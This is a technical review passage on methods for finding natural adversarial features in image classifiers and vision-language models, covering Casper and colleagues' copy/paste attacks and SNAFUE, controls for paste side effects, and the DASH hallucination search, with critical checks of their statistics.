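They used the generator in three ways. In a patch attack, it produced a complete square image, which they pasted over a sixteenth of a photograph. In a region attack, they started with a generated image and replaced the generator's activations in one square area, so that the later layers blended the new feature into its surroundings. To make a generalized patch, they started with a region attack, kept the tenth of the pixels that it had changed most, and cut out the resulting irregular shape so that they could paste it anywhere.

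If $\delta$ is the change to the generator's activations, the training procedure searches for

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \underset{x,\,t,\,l}{\mathbb{E}} \Big[ L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big) \Big]$$

As in Brown and colleagues' objective for the toaster sticker, the average runs over random source images $x$, transformations $t$ and locations $l$. $A$ produces the attacked image, $C$ is the classifier and $y$ the target class. The cross-entropy $L_{\text{x-ent}}$ is the negative logarithm of the confidence in $y$, so it is about 0.03 at 97 per cent confidence and 4.6 at 1 per cent. The second term is a penalty on how the feature looks. For an attacked image $a$ with an inserted feature $p$, it has four parts:

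$$L_{\text{reg}} = \lambda_1\,TV(a) + \lambda_2\,F(p) + \lambda_3\,H(p) - \lambda_4\,K(p)$$

The $\lambda$s weight the terms. $TV$, the total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, which feature visualization methods also penalize. The other three terms apply to the feature alone, cut out and resized into its own image. $F$ comes from BigGAN's discriminator, which was trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, and is high when the feature looks fake. $H$ is the entropy of a second classifier's confidences. It is low when that classifier puts most of its confidence in one class, so penalizing it makes the feature resemble one particular class. $K$ is the second classifier's cross-entropy for the target class. It has a minus sign, so training lowers that classifier's confidence that the feature alone belongs to the target class. Casper and colleagues called these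 three terms disguise regularizers. They used adversarially trained networks as the second classifier because these gave patches that were easier to interpret.

A comparison of seven versions of the method used 250 patches from each and tested every patch on 100 images. The version without a generator or disguise terms, which was Brown and colleagues' pixel-space method, fooled the classifier least. The ten best of another 100 patches were also printed and photographed beside nine objects. The mean confidence in the target class was 31 per cent, and the patches lost less than half of their effect when printed and photographed.

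For the copy/paste attacks, Casper and colleagues omitted the disguise terms. They generated a set of patches for one source class and one target class, looked for motifs that resembled real objects, and pasted in photographs of those objects. Patches that made a ResNet-50 label bees as flies contained coloured balls, so they tried traffic lights. In one photograph, the classifier gave "bee" 55 per cent confidence before the paste and "fly" 97 per cent after it. They also tried blue objects, based on patches designed to make the network label Indian elephants as African ones, and these worked too.

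They compared this with a simpler approach based on the activation atlas, using synthetic images that strongly activated the source class or the target class. The images for "fly" contained little that resembled a traffic light, and those for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". The blue and the coloured balls showed up only in patches trained on the source images. This supports training the patches on source images when the two classes are closely related, though the evidence is only a few pairs that the researchers compared by eye.

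Casper and colleagues also reversed one attack by pasting bees into photographs of traffic lights, and the classifier again predicted "fly". Their point was that the patches for this attack differed from the patches for turning bees into flies, although the target was the same. They did not claim that the reversed examples were necessarily adversarial, since a bee does look like a fly.

It is hard to say how reliable the predictions are. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural patches for each attack, except the traffic light attack, which had no such limit. They tested the attacks on 50 images of the source class and showed the six with the largest rise in confidence in the target class. Those six would look impressive even if the patch had a small average effect. They did not count the motifs they thought they saw in patches but could not confirm, and they called the evaluation a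 proof of concept.

### Other reasons why the label may change

Even a paste that reliably changes the label alters the image in several ways at once. It hides part of the original picture, introduces an artificial edge, and puts an object at a particular size and position in a scene where it may not belong. Any of these could cause the error.

Hiding part of a picture is enough to change its label when the two classes are similar. Suppose again that a three-class classifier gives a picture the scores 2 for bee, 1 for fly and 0 for traffic light. Somebody then covers half the bee with a grey square, and the score for bee falls to 0.5 while the others stay the same. The confidences become about 31 per cent for bee, 51 per cent for fly and 19 per cent for traffic light, so the label changes to "fly" even though the score for fly hasn't risen. Bees and flies, whales and sharks, and frying pans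 and woks are pairs in which the target may already be the second choice. Researchers can partly guard against this by reporting the scores as well as the label. The rise to 97 per cent in Casper and colleagues' example would be surprising if the traffic light had only covered up the bee.

The size of the pasted picture has a more complicated effect. A ResNet averages each feature over a grid of 49 positions before the last layer. If a feature has the value 10 wherever there is red stitching and 0 everywhere else, a baseball that covers four positions raises the average to 0.8, and one that covers sixteen raises it to 3.3. But a larger ball also activates more of the features for "baseball", which is presumably why Carter and colleagues' grey whale was classified first as a shark and then, as the ball grew, as a ball. Mu and Andreas found that the original label didn't change if the pasted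 picture was too small. Over the sizes and positions they tried, the igloo pasted into the corridor changed the label quite reliably, while a paste that turned a street into a fire escape was less reliable.

Shrinking a picture may also change what it looks like. One of Casper and colleagues' disguised patches was clearly a crane at full size, and the classifier labelled it as one. Its target class was "pufferfish", and they noticed that its colours and patterning also resembled a pufferfish. They suspected that its crane-like features mattered less once the patch was small. Someone inspecting a patch at full size may therefore name the wrong feature.

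The baseball's position matters in real networks, unlike in the simplified average above, because the filters also respond to what surrounds an object and because a paste covers different things in different places. This is probably part of why Carter and colleagues did better when they could choose the corner.

### Errors far from the paste

The most extensive evidence on these side effects comes from object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and give each box a label and a confidence score. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) used images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined every object. They cut an object out of one image along its outline, pasted it into another, and moved it across that image in small steps, running the detector at each position. A step of ten pixels gave about a thousand test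 images per pair of original images. They chose most of the pairs at random and used no optimization.

In the example that gave the paper its title, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved an elephant around a picture of a living room. The detector missed the elephant completely at many locations and labelled it "chair" at one. Detections of other objects changed too, including objects the elephant did not touch. The detector missed a cup and some books, and it labelled a chair "couch". In another scene, they added a keyboard to a picture of two hot dogs on a table. The detector recognized the keyboard but now labelled one of the hot dogs, which was partly covered, as both a sandwich and a doughnut. When the keyboard was elsewhere, it labelled the other hot dog "teddy bear".

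To measure how common this was, they compared the detections before and after the paste in 29 images. They paired boxes with the same label to maximize the total overlap, then divided that total by the number of boxes, leaving one out for the pasted object. If a scene had four objects and the detector still found three of them in exactly the same places, the score would be 3/4, or 0.75. They counted a placement as affected when the score fell below a threshold. Only major disruption counts at a low threshold, while even a slightly shifted box can count at 0.99.

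| Placements included | Affected at threshold 0.5 (%) | At 0.7 (%) | At 0.99 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6 | 31.3 | 75.6 |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other object's box | 6.7 | 8.2 | 51.3 |
| Pasted object covers no part of another object's box | 4.5 | 4.95 | 22.4 |

Most of the serious disruption evidently came from covering other objects. Some remained when nothing was covered, so controlling for occlusion alone is not enough.

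The unfamiliar combination of objects might explain the rest, since the detectors had probably never been trained on an elephant among books, but Rosenfeld and colleagues found similar errors when they copied an object to another place in its own image, which added no new kind of object. The detectors labelled the foot of a copied cow a "remote" when it was next to a television. They labelled the bottom of a copied plant a handbag or a cup when part of the plant was hidden and a person's hand was nearby. Surroundings seem to matter in these cases. The researchers also suggested that the cutting left abrupt edges unlike those in the training photographs. Another possible cause was the step in which a detector discards all but the strongest of several overlapping boxes. If the paste removes a strong box, a weaker one that it had suppressed can reappear and affect neighbouring boxes in turn.

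They considered interference between features the most likely root cause, and illustrated it with a half-hidden cat that the detector YOLOv3 had labelled "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the cat's bounding box did not change the label. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". So pixels that were not part of the cat, both inside and outside its box, could affect its label. An image classifier is, if anything, more vulnerable to this, because it has no boxes and combines features from the whole picture.

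These were convolutional detectors from 2018, and the best of the five in the main experiments took almost two seconds per image. The percentages may not hold for current detectors or VLMs, which would need to be measured separately. The experimenter has the same problem with any model, because a paste changes more than one thing.

### Controls that isolate the feature

A control keeps as many of the paste's side effects as possible but removes the feature of interest. Suppose a model labels 2 of 100 bee photographs "fly", and pasting in a traffic light raises that number to 40, a success rate of 38 percentage points. If a scrambled traffic light of the same size, in the same places, raises the number from 2 to 12, its success rate is 10 points. Only the remaining 28 points can be attributed to something that scrambling destroys, such as the round lamps and their arrangement.

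The simplest control is a random patch. Carter and colleagues compared each of their attacks with a patch of random noise to check that the paste was not just hiding evidence for the original class. Noise covers the picture as well as a baseball does, but its unusual texture may favour some classes. Pieces of randomly chosen photographs would be a closer match, since they also have natural textures and the same artificial edge. If a researcher picks the best corner and size for the baseball, they should do the same for the control patch.

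A target-class patch is a picture of the class that the attack targets. Brown and colleagues used this control when they pasted in a real toaster, and it measures how much an ordinary picture of the target changes the classifier's output. Casper and colleagues found that natural pictures of the target class, inserted as patches, produced a mean confidence in that class of only 0.0024, or 0.0018 when they cropped the patch from the middle of the picture. Confidence spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be 0.001 for each class. These averages cover randomly chosen targets and served as a baseline for the synthetic patches. For the traffic light, the equivalent control would be a fly pasted into the same photographs of bees, which is a kind of control that belongs to the automated version of the attack.

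Pasting in new photographs of the same concept shows whether the attack depends on the concept or on one particular picture. If one photograph of a traffic light works, the cause might be the dark casing or a patch of sky. If twenty photographs of different traffic lights work about equally well, a general claim about traffic lights is safer, though the photographs will still share some features, such as bright colours. Trying ten photographs and keeping the successful ones is a reasonable way to find an attack, but the report should include all ten, because showing only the successes makes the concept look more dependable than it is.

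| Study | Source images | Checks on the pasted feature |
|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues | 1,000 per pair of classes | Random-noise patch, ten patches per pair, four corners, several sizes |
| Mu and Andreas | Individual examples | Size and position, three other networks |
| Hernandez and colleagues | 3 | None reported |
| Casper and colleagues (2021) | 50 per attack, best 6 shown | Up to ten natural patches tried for most attacks, target-class patches for the synthetic attacks only |

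Removing a feature tests a different claim from adding it. A pasted baseball can show that stitching is enough to produce the label "great white shark" in some pictures, even if stitching plays no part in the classifier's ordinary errors. To test whether it does, a researcher would take real photographs that the classifier mislabels this way, remove the suspected feature, and see whether the classifier then gives the correct label. Inpainting can replace the feature with a plausible background, but none of the four hand-designed studies used it. The test would also need a control, such as inpainting another region of the same size, because the filling may leave artifacts.

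A cruder form of removal is to paint over objects. *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* (2018) tests two detectors on COCO by covering every object of one category at a time with grey. Comparing the results with those on the original images indicates how much the detectors relied on that category to recognize others. If both detectors depend on the same pairs of categories, the dependence probably comes from the dataset. But this method replaces one unusual feature with another, because the grey shapes also have outlines and sharp edges.

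Hernandez and colleagues instead removed features inside the network, by switching off neurons. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes after writing the correct class name in a corner of half the training images. The network classified 58.8 per cent of test images correctly when they carried randomly chosen class names, compared with 69.9 per cent without the misleading text. Using MILAN's descriptions, they identified 300 neurons related to text, and switching off just 13 of them raised accuracy on the mislabelled images by 4.9 points. As a control, they switched off neurons in the same order of importance but ignored the descriptions, which raised accuracy by less than 1 point. This is better causal evidence than their three pasted images, but they knew what to look for because they had added the text themselves. With an ordinary classifier, a researcher would first have to find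 real photographs in which the suspected feature and the error occur together.

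## Finding natural patches automatically with embeddings

Designing copy/paste attacks by hand takes effort for every pair of source and target classes, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 999,000 such pairs. In 2022, Casper and colleagues presented an automated version, Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings (SNAFUE), at a workshop on machine-learning safety. A person only has to look at the ten photographs the search returns and work out what they have in common.

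In one example, the source class was "photocopier" and the target class was "printer". The program trained synthetic patches that make the classifier label photocopiers as printers, then searched for real photographs with similar embeddings. The search returned pictures of cats, which nobody had suggested, and pasting these into photographs of photocopiers could cause the same misclassification.

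### From synthetic patches to photographs

SNAFUE first trains 30 synthetic patches for the chosen pair of classes and keeps the 10 that work best. It makes them by altering the inner activations of the BigGAN generator, much as Casper and colleagues did in 2021. It also alters the generator's inputs, which Casper and colleagues found gave better patches. It keeps only one of the earlier disguise terms, the penalty for looking like the target class, presumably because no person has to recognize these patches.

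Next, the program computes an embedding of each synthetic patch using the classifier under attack. In these experiments the classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and each embedding consisted of the 512 activations in its penultimate layer. The network has already replaced negative activations with zero at this point, so every cosine similarity lies between 0 and 1. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that this layer was more effective than other embeddings. It makes sense to use the classifier's own layer because the search needs photographs that this classifier treats like the synthetic patch, even if CLIP or a person would not find them similar.

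The program has already embedded a large pool of natural images in the same way. It compares each image with the ten synthetic patches and records the highest similarity. It discards any candidate for which the classifier ranks the target class among its ten most likely labels, and keeps the 300 remaining candidates with the highest recorded similarity. Then it pastes each one into all 50 validation photographs of the source class, at random positions, and keeps the 10 that raise the confidence in the target class most. Each pasted patch is 100 by 100 pixels in a 256 by 256 image, or about 15 per cent of the area.

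The filter on the ten most likely labels removes pictures of printers because using them would make the attack trivial. It can also remove useful images. If the classifier labeled a photograph of a bread bin "printer" on its own, the filter would discard it, even though the bread bin would be an excellent natural adversarial feature.

Embeddings save a lot of computation. Testing every candidate directly would mean pasting 265,457 natural patches into each of 50 photographs, which makes about 13.3 million composite images for one source class. SNAFUE uses 15,000 composites to screen the 300 finalists and about 61,000 to train the synthetic patches, assuming 64 batches of 32 insertions for each of the 30 patches. The total, about 76,000, is roughly 170 times smaller, although each training composite takes more computation than a screening one because it also requires gradients.

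SNAFUE's advantage over brute-force search shrinks as the number of target classes grows. One pass through the classifier gives the confidences for all 1,000 classes, so a brute-force search could reuse the same 13.3 million composites for every target, while SNAFUE has to train new synthetic patches for each one. With five targets per source class, as in the largest experiment, the ratio falls to about 35.

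### Weighting features and patches

Synthetic patches trained for the same attack share some features and differ in others. Casper and colleagues wanted the search to rely less on features that vary widely from patch to patch. Let $V_{ij}$ be the value of feature $j$ in the embedding of synthetic patch $i$, and let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the synthetic patches. The coefficient of variation compares the two, and the feature's weight $w_j$ falls as it rises:

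$$\text{cv}_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j + \epsilon}, \qquad w_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \text{cv}_j > 1 \\ 1 - \text{cv}_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The small positive number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A feature with the same value in every patch gets a weight of 1, and a feature whose standard deviation exceeds its mean gets 0.

A further weight, $h_i$, applies to whole patches and should give the more successful ones more influence. If $\delta_i$ is the average rise in confidence in the target class that patch $i$ causes, then

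$$h_i = \frac{\delta_i - \delta_{\min}}{\delta_{\max} - \delta_{\min}}$$

The program treats a negative rise as zero. The best patch gets the weight 1 and the worst gets 0.

Suppose there are only three synthetic patches and three features. The first feature has the values 4, 5 and 6, with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, so its weight is 0.8. The second has the values 3, 2 and 1, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so its weight is 0.5. The third appears in only one patch, with the values 0, 3 and 0, mean 1 and standard deviation 1.73, so its weight is 0.

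| Synthetic patch | Embedding | After $w$ | Rise in confidence | $h$ | After $w$ and $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3, 0) | (3.2, 1.5, 0) | 0.6 | 1 | (3.2, 1.5, 0) |
| B | (5, 2, 3) | (4, 1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.4 | (1.6, 0.4, 0) |
| C | (6, 1, 0) | (4.8, 0.5, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

A natural candidate with the embedding (2, 1, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0.75 to patch A. Its similarity to patch B is 0.73, and it is 0.73 both before and after the program multiplies B by 0.4. Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of an embedding, so a positive $h_i$ cancels out:

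$$\cos(u, h_i v_i) = \frac{h_i\,(u \cdot v_i)}{\|u\|\; h_i\,\|v_i\|} = \cos(u, v_i)$$

The weight $h$ therefore has an effect only where it is zero, which removes the least effective patch, or all the patches tied for last place. The others have equal influence. A candidate that matches B perfectly ranks as high as one that matches A perfectly, although A was twice as effective. If the released code follows the published formula, the search does not favour successful patches as Casper and colleagues described. Multiplying the similarities by $h$, instead of the embeddings, would have favoured them, and would have reduced the 0.73 to 0.29.

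The weight $w$ changes the ranking, but the formulas apply it only to the synthetic patches, not to the candidates. As a result, the search prefers candidates without a zero-weight feature, when one might expect it to ignore that feature. For example, candidates with the embeddings (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 2) differ only in the third feature, which has zero weight, but the first has a similarity to A of almost exactly 1 and the second has 0.75.

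These quirks probably matter less than they would if the method stopped at the ranking, because the program tests all 300 selected candidates directly. The weights only influence which candidates it tests.

### The candidate pool

Casper and colleagues took the natural patches from four collections of images. They listed 50,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, 100,000 from Tiny ImageNet (ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels), 57,500 from OpenSurfaces (a catalogue of surfaces and materials) and 37,953 from Broden (labelled images that researchers use to study neurons). For one experiment they added four images of trojan triggers. These figures add up to 245,457, but they gave the total as 265,457.

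The missing 20,000 images may be from Tiny ImageNet. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*, it has 200 classes, each with 500 training, 50 validation and 50 test images. The 100,000 in the list match the training images alone, and the validation and test images would add exactly 20,000. On either count, more than 60 per cent of the pool comes from ImageNet, so the search mostly tests objects that the classifier already has classes for.

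### Attacks between similar classes

In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested whether SNAFUE could replace the people who designed earlier attacks. They knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers, three each from Carter and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues, and their own 2021 work. They left out the 2021 attempt to make traffic lights look like flies because they later judged that its examples had not caused the intended error. SNAFUE found patches that worked for all nine pairs of classes. In most cases the patches had features similar to those people had found, and some had features that nobody had reported.

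This is a good result for the automation but a limited test of the search. All nine pairs were already known to be vulnerable to attack, and for the three from Hernandez and colleagues, the patches again had to work on only one photograph.

The largest experiment covered every ImageNet class. For each class, Casper and colleagues averaged the classifier's confidences over its validation images and chose the five wrong classes with the highest averages as targets. This gave 5,000 pairs of similar classes, and they tested ten natural patches for each pair, or 50,000 in total. They counted a patch as successful if its success rate, measured against the same images without the patch, was at least 50 per cent.

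| Attack | Patches tested | Patches at or above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Similar classes, all ten patches per pair | 50,000 | 3,451 (6.9%) |
| Similar classes, best patch per pair | 5,000 | 963 (19.3%) |
| Similar classes, patches cut from target-class images | not stated | 10.4% |
| Clothing to traffic, all ten patches per pair | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) |

All 3,451 successful patches must belong to the 963 pairs whose best patch succeeded, an average of about 3.6 per pair. (Casper and colleagues printed 19.5 per cent for the best patches, but 963 out of 5,000 is 19.3.) For the other 4,037 pairs, the search found no patch that worked on half of the images. The flaws it finds seem concentrated in a minority of pairs, where several photographs work.

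As a control, which the 2021 traffic light attack lacked, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centre of ordinary target-class images. They screened these at the same ratio as SNAFUE's patches, keeping one in thirty, and the target-class patches did better. For example, pasting in a printer is, on average, a more reliable way to get this classifier to label a photocopier as a printer than pasting in the best unrelated picture in the pool.

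That doesn't defeat the purpose of the search, because a printer is good evidence for "printer" and its success reveals no flaw in the classifier. Patches that the classifier did not itself associate with the target still reached two thirds of the control's success rate. But the 3,451 successful patches include some that resemble the target and got past the filter, as the African elephants did when the target was "Indian elephant". Casper and colleagues did not count these, so the share of patches that are both successful and adversarial is below 6.9 per cent by an unknown amount.

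Casper and colleagues did not report a control with randomly chosen photographs, which would have been just as informative. If the program drew 300 candidates from the pool at random, tested them on the 50 source images and kept the best 10, some would succeed merely by covering part of the source object. The difference between the random patches' success rate and 6.9 per cent would measure how much the embeddings contributed.

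The published success rates are probably somewhat too high for another reason. The ImageNet validation set has only 50 images of each class, and the program used all of them to choose the ten patches. Casper and colleagues then appear to have calculated the success rates on the same 50. A patch that happened to suit these images was more likely to be chosen, and would do less well on new images. The control has the same problem, so the comparison with it still holds.

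### Fooling at least one image

Casper and colleagues also reported that, in all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one natural patch fooled the classifier on at least one source image. It sounds as if SNAFUE almost never fails, but the measure is very easy to satisfy. Each pair has ten patches and 50 source images, which gives 500 chances. If each composite had a 1 per cent chance of getting the target label, whatever the patch showed, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one success would be

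$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

At 1.7 per cent, the expected number of failures among 5,000 pairs would be about one, as in the experiment. Real composites are not independent, since the same photographs and patches recur, but the calculation shows that a low rate is enough to produce this result. The five targets were also the classes that the classifier already confused most with the source. The classifier may have given some source photographs the target label before any patch was pasted, and these would count as successes unless they were excluded.

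### Attacks between unrelated classes

Casper and colleagues then ran a more practical test, based on the concern that a self-driving car's vision system may fail to detect pedestrians. ImageNet has no pedestrian class, so they used ten clothing classes as sources, such as jeans, suits and trench coats, because people usually appear in these pictures. The ten targets were things found in traffic, including fire engines, streetcars and traffic lights. They tested all 100 source-target pairs.

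The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the source images, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. Casper and colleagues reported in 2023 that 54 per cent of the natural patches fooled the classifier on at least one source image, and that 87 of the 100 pairs had such a patch. If every composite had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 1.5 per cent would produce the 54 per cent figure. Nearly every pair would then have a successful patch, so the lower figure of 87 suggests that the successes were concentrated in some pairs.

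Casper and colleagues left open whether the poor result was a limitation of SNAFUE or of copy/paste attacks in general. The pool may have lacked the right photographs, or perhaps no photograph has the mix of features that would make the classifier label a suit as a fire engine. A synthetic patch can combine features freely, while real objects also have features that point to other classes.

The search itself could also miss strong patches. Cosine similarity ignores strength, so a picture with the synthetic patch's mix of features at a third of the strength can rank first but barely change the classifier's scores. The program also embeds each patch on its own, but the attack uses it as a small part of a scene, where the network may respond to it differently. Both problems would matter more for unrelated classes, where the patch has to change the scores a lot, than for similar ones, where a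 small change may be enough.

The result shows that a search of this kind can find almost nothing even when the model is clearly vulnerable, since the synthetic patches fooled it on most of the same images. It is weak evidence about whether self-driving cars will miss pedestrians, because an ImageNet classifier gives one label to a whole picture and this one wasn't trained for driving.

### How many patches the search needs

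Casper and colleagues acknowledged that their choices to train 30 synthetic patches, keep 10 and screen 300 natural patches were arbitrary. They tested the effect of varying these numbers on 100 randomly chosen pairs of classes. Screening more natural patches gave better final patches, but varying the number of synthetic patches between 4 and 64 made little difference.

Casper and colleagues attributed this to redundancy. Synthetic patches trained for the same pair of classes tend to be alike, so a few guide the search about as well as many. Training them takes most of the time, and training 4 would take less than a seventh as long as training 30. But if several unrelated features can make the network classify a photocopier as a printer, ten similar patches will lead the search to one of them and miss the others. They suggested training the patches to be more diverse.

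The improvement from screening more candidates would appear whether or not the embeddings were useful, because the best 10 of 300 photographs will usually beat the best 10 of 30, even in a random set.

### Where the search fails

In their 2023 paper, Casper and colleagues described five ways SNAFUE can fail to give an informative result. These failures can overlap, and the researchers did not report how common each one is.

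There are two ways the search can miss the feature responsible for a flaw. The pool may not contain it, or the program may rank it too low. The second happened in a test where the pool contained the triggers of four planted trojans and the program recovered only two. A user who gets ten weak patches for a pair of classes can't tell whether the pool lacked the feature, the program ranked it too low, or the model has no flaw.

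The other three failures are visible in the patches themselves. Some patches resemble the target class, like the African elephants. Others have nothing obvious in common. When the source was "damselfly" and the target "dragonfly", the search returned pictures too varied to describe simply. Casper and colleagues treated this as a failure, and such a set does fail to explain the model, even if all ten patches change the label.

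In the remaining kind, the patches have too much in common, as the redbones and vizslas did. More patches from the same search might not help, because they would tend to show the same mixture of features. A person could separate the features by hand, for example by pasting in grass without a dog and a brown dog on a plain floor. SNAFUE would then have supplied the hypotheses, but the person would still have to run the experiments to choose between them.

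In the abstract of their 2022 paper, Casper and colleagues reported hundreds of sets of vulnerabilities that are easy to describe. The counts of successful patches support the "hundreds", but there is no count of how many sets a person could describe. Casper and colleagues said that the sets shown in the paper were some of their favourites.

### Writing the description automatically

A person still has to look at each set of ten patches, which is a lot of work for 5,000 pairs. Casper and colleagues tried to automate this as well. They captioned each of the ten patches separately with BLIP, an image-captioning model. They then gave the ten captions to ChatGPT (version 3.5) and asked for one simple caption describing what all or most of the images had in common.

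Casper and colleagues tried this on five sets. It worked for the cats that make envelopes look like cartons and the young children who make tandem bicycles look like tricycles. For the black and white birds associated with killer whales and the red and orange cars associated with fiddler crabs, the summaries named the objects but missed some important qualities. For the parallel lines associated with spatulas, ChatGPT found no common theme. They concluded that a person was clearly better at the task than this combination of models.

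The two successes were the sets that Casper and colleagues had attributed to dataset bias, and the other three were the ones they had attributed to the model's learned representations. With five sets this could be chance, but it could also be because each photograph was captioned separately. A caption of a single photograph usually names the main object, which was the answer in the two successful sets. A caption for a red car may well leave out that the car is red, and ChatGPT never saw the pictures. A model given all ten patches together would at least have the colours and patterns available. Captions of single images may therefore be most likely to miss the flaws that people would find hardest to guess.

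### What a pool can and can't reveal

SNAFUE can only return images that are already in its pool. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* argues more generally that methods that depend on a dataset can only show how a model handles features the user already has pictures of, and that the user may learn as much by looking directly at how the model classifies those pictures. Many failures of deployed models come from features that no one thought to collect.

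Even so, Casper and colleagues included SNAFUE in that paper as a method for finding failures outside the available data. They argued that it can combine familiar natural features in new ways. The number of possible combinations supports this. Pasting 265,457 patches into 50,000 validation photographs allows about 13 billion composites, even without varying the size or position of the patches, and hardly any of these scenes would exist in a collection of photographs. For example, cats and envelopes are both common in ImageNet, but a study of the classifier's errors on the validation set would have been unlikely to connect them, as the image of the cat on the envelope did.

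This reply answers the objection for combinations but not for single features. A pool without cats can't reveal that cats make envelopes look like cartons, however many composites it allows. The combinations are also less varied than one might expect from 13 billion of them. Each joins one patch to one photograph with a visible edge, so the search would miss a flaw that requires an object to be in a natural position or two objects to appear together. In the large experiment, Casper and colleagues also searched only pairs of classes that the model already confused, about half of one per cent of all pairs.

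Users can enlarge the pool quite easily because the images need no labels and the program embeds each new one only once. The method would also accept computer-generated textures, although the results would then no longer be natural patches. Somebody testing a model for factory inspection could fill the pool with pictures of that factory, which would probably give more relevant patches than a pool made up mostly of ImageNet images.

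### The dependence on synthetic patches

SNAFUE needs a query however large the pool is, and it creates one by generator-space optimization. This requires the classifier's weights, to backpropagate gradients from the target class, and a generator that can produce suitable images. BigGAN worked for ImageNet because it was trained on the same 1,000 classes. If the generator can't produce a feature, or the optimization settles on a different one, nothing directs the search toward that feature.

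SNAFUE is thus more a way to translate synthetic patches into photographs than an alternative to making them. This is still useful because the photographs contain no hidden pattern from an optimizer. They lose a little of the synthetic patches' strength for a few hundred pairs of similar classes, and almost all of it for clothing and traffic.

People have rarely used the method since. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which Nguyen used SNAFUE to look for four hidden trojan triggers and identified one, the fewest of the five entries. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on a newer kind of model, such as a vision transformer or a VLM, so the evidence comes from ResNets, which date from 2015.

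A VLM outputs text, so anyone rerunning the experiment on one would have to decide what counts as the target class and how to measure the model's confidence in it. They would also have to replace the feature weights if the new embeddings contained negative numbers, because the formula for $w$ assumes that each feature has a mean of zero or more. A negative mean makes the coefficient of variation negative and raises the weight above 1, so the features that varied most between the synthetic patches would gain influence instead of losing it.

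## Retrieving failure images from web-scale collections

A search can avoid the side effects of pasting by looking for unedited photographs that a model gets wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, an early collection of such photographs, by running classifiers on every candidate. Web collections are now too large to test this way. Testing a VLM on 380 kinds of object across every image in ReLAION-5B, a public collection of some five billion captioned web images, would take about 1.9 trillion questions. Researchers therefore use embeddings to choose the few photographs worth testing.

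*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) automated such a search for object hallucinations, in which a VLM reports an object that isn't in the photograph. It prompts the VLM with a question such as "Can you see a dam in this image?" and an instruction to answer only yes or no. If there is no dam, a "yes" is a failure. The object's name is the equivalent of a target class, which SNAFUE would also need, and the confidence is the probability that the VLM's next word is "Yes".

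The search for failures covered PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT that share an image encoder but use different language models, Vicuna and Mistral. The 380 objects came from four image datasets and ranged from very common things to ones that hardly appear in any dataset.

### Fifty queries for each object

DASH has two variants, which produce the queries differently. In DASH-LLM, the language model Llama 3.1-70B writes 50 short descriptions of scenes where the object often appears and that might lead a model to report it. The descriptions must not mention the object or its parts. For "hummingbird", the instructions give the example of a bird feeder in a lush garden, one of the associations Hendrycks and colleagues had noticed by eye. The language model then checks its list for mistakes and repetitions.

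These descriptions are guesses about VLMs in general, and the model under test plays no part in writing them. DASH-OPT starts from the same 50 descriptions and turns each one into a picture that fools that particular model. It uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that usually turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a text. Augustin and colleagues chose a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one step, which greatly reduces the computation. Let $C$ stand for the generator's inputs, which are the noise and two encodings of the text, and let $q(C)$ be the resulting picture. The program searches for the inputs that minimize $L_{\text{vlm}} + L_{\text{det}}$, where

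$$L_{\text{vlm}}(C) = -\log p_{\text{vlm}}\big(\text{Yes} \mid q(C), \text{question}\big), \qquad L_{\text{det}}(C) = -\log\big(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{object} \mid q(C))\big)$$

The loss $L_{\text{vlm}}$ falls as the VLM becomes more confident in "Yes". The loss $L_{\text{det}}$ rises with the confidence of OWLv2, an object detector that can look for any object a user names. Without $L_{\text{det}}$, the easiest way to make a VLM report a pill bottle would be to generate an image that contains one.

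In one example, the starting picture was generated from a description of slippers next to furniture. LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna gave "Yes" for "pill bottle" a probability of 21 per cent, so the loss $L_{\text{vlm}}$ was 1.56. Optimization raised the probability to 87 per cent and reduced the loss to 0.14. The detector still found no pill bottle, so $L_{\text{det}}$ was zero. If the new picture had shown an obvious pill bottle that the detector recognized with 90 per cent confidence, $L_{\text{det}}$ alone would have been 2.3, which is worse than the starting picture.

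This method uses generator-space optimization, as SNAFUE does, and again uses the synthetic images only as queries. For PaliGemma, each picture takes 25 steps and about 50 seconds, so making 50 pictures for each of 380 objects takes roughly 11 days on a single A100 processor. The method also needs the VLM's weights to calculate gradients. DASH-LLM needs only the model's answers, so people could use it on a commercial model available only over the internet.

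### Two rounds of retrieval

Both variants work the same way from here on. The program embeds each query with CLIP and retrieves the 20 nearest photographs from ReLAION-5B, or 1,000 per object. SNAFUE uses the attacked classifier's embeddings for this step, but doing the same here would mean running five billion images through every VLM under test, whereas a CLIP index of the collection already exists.

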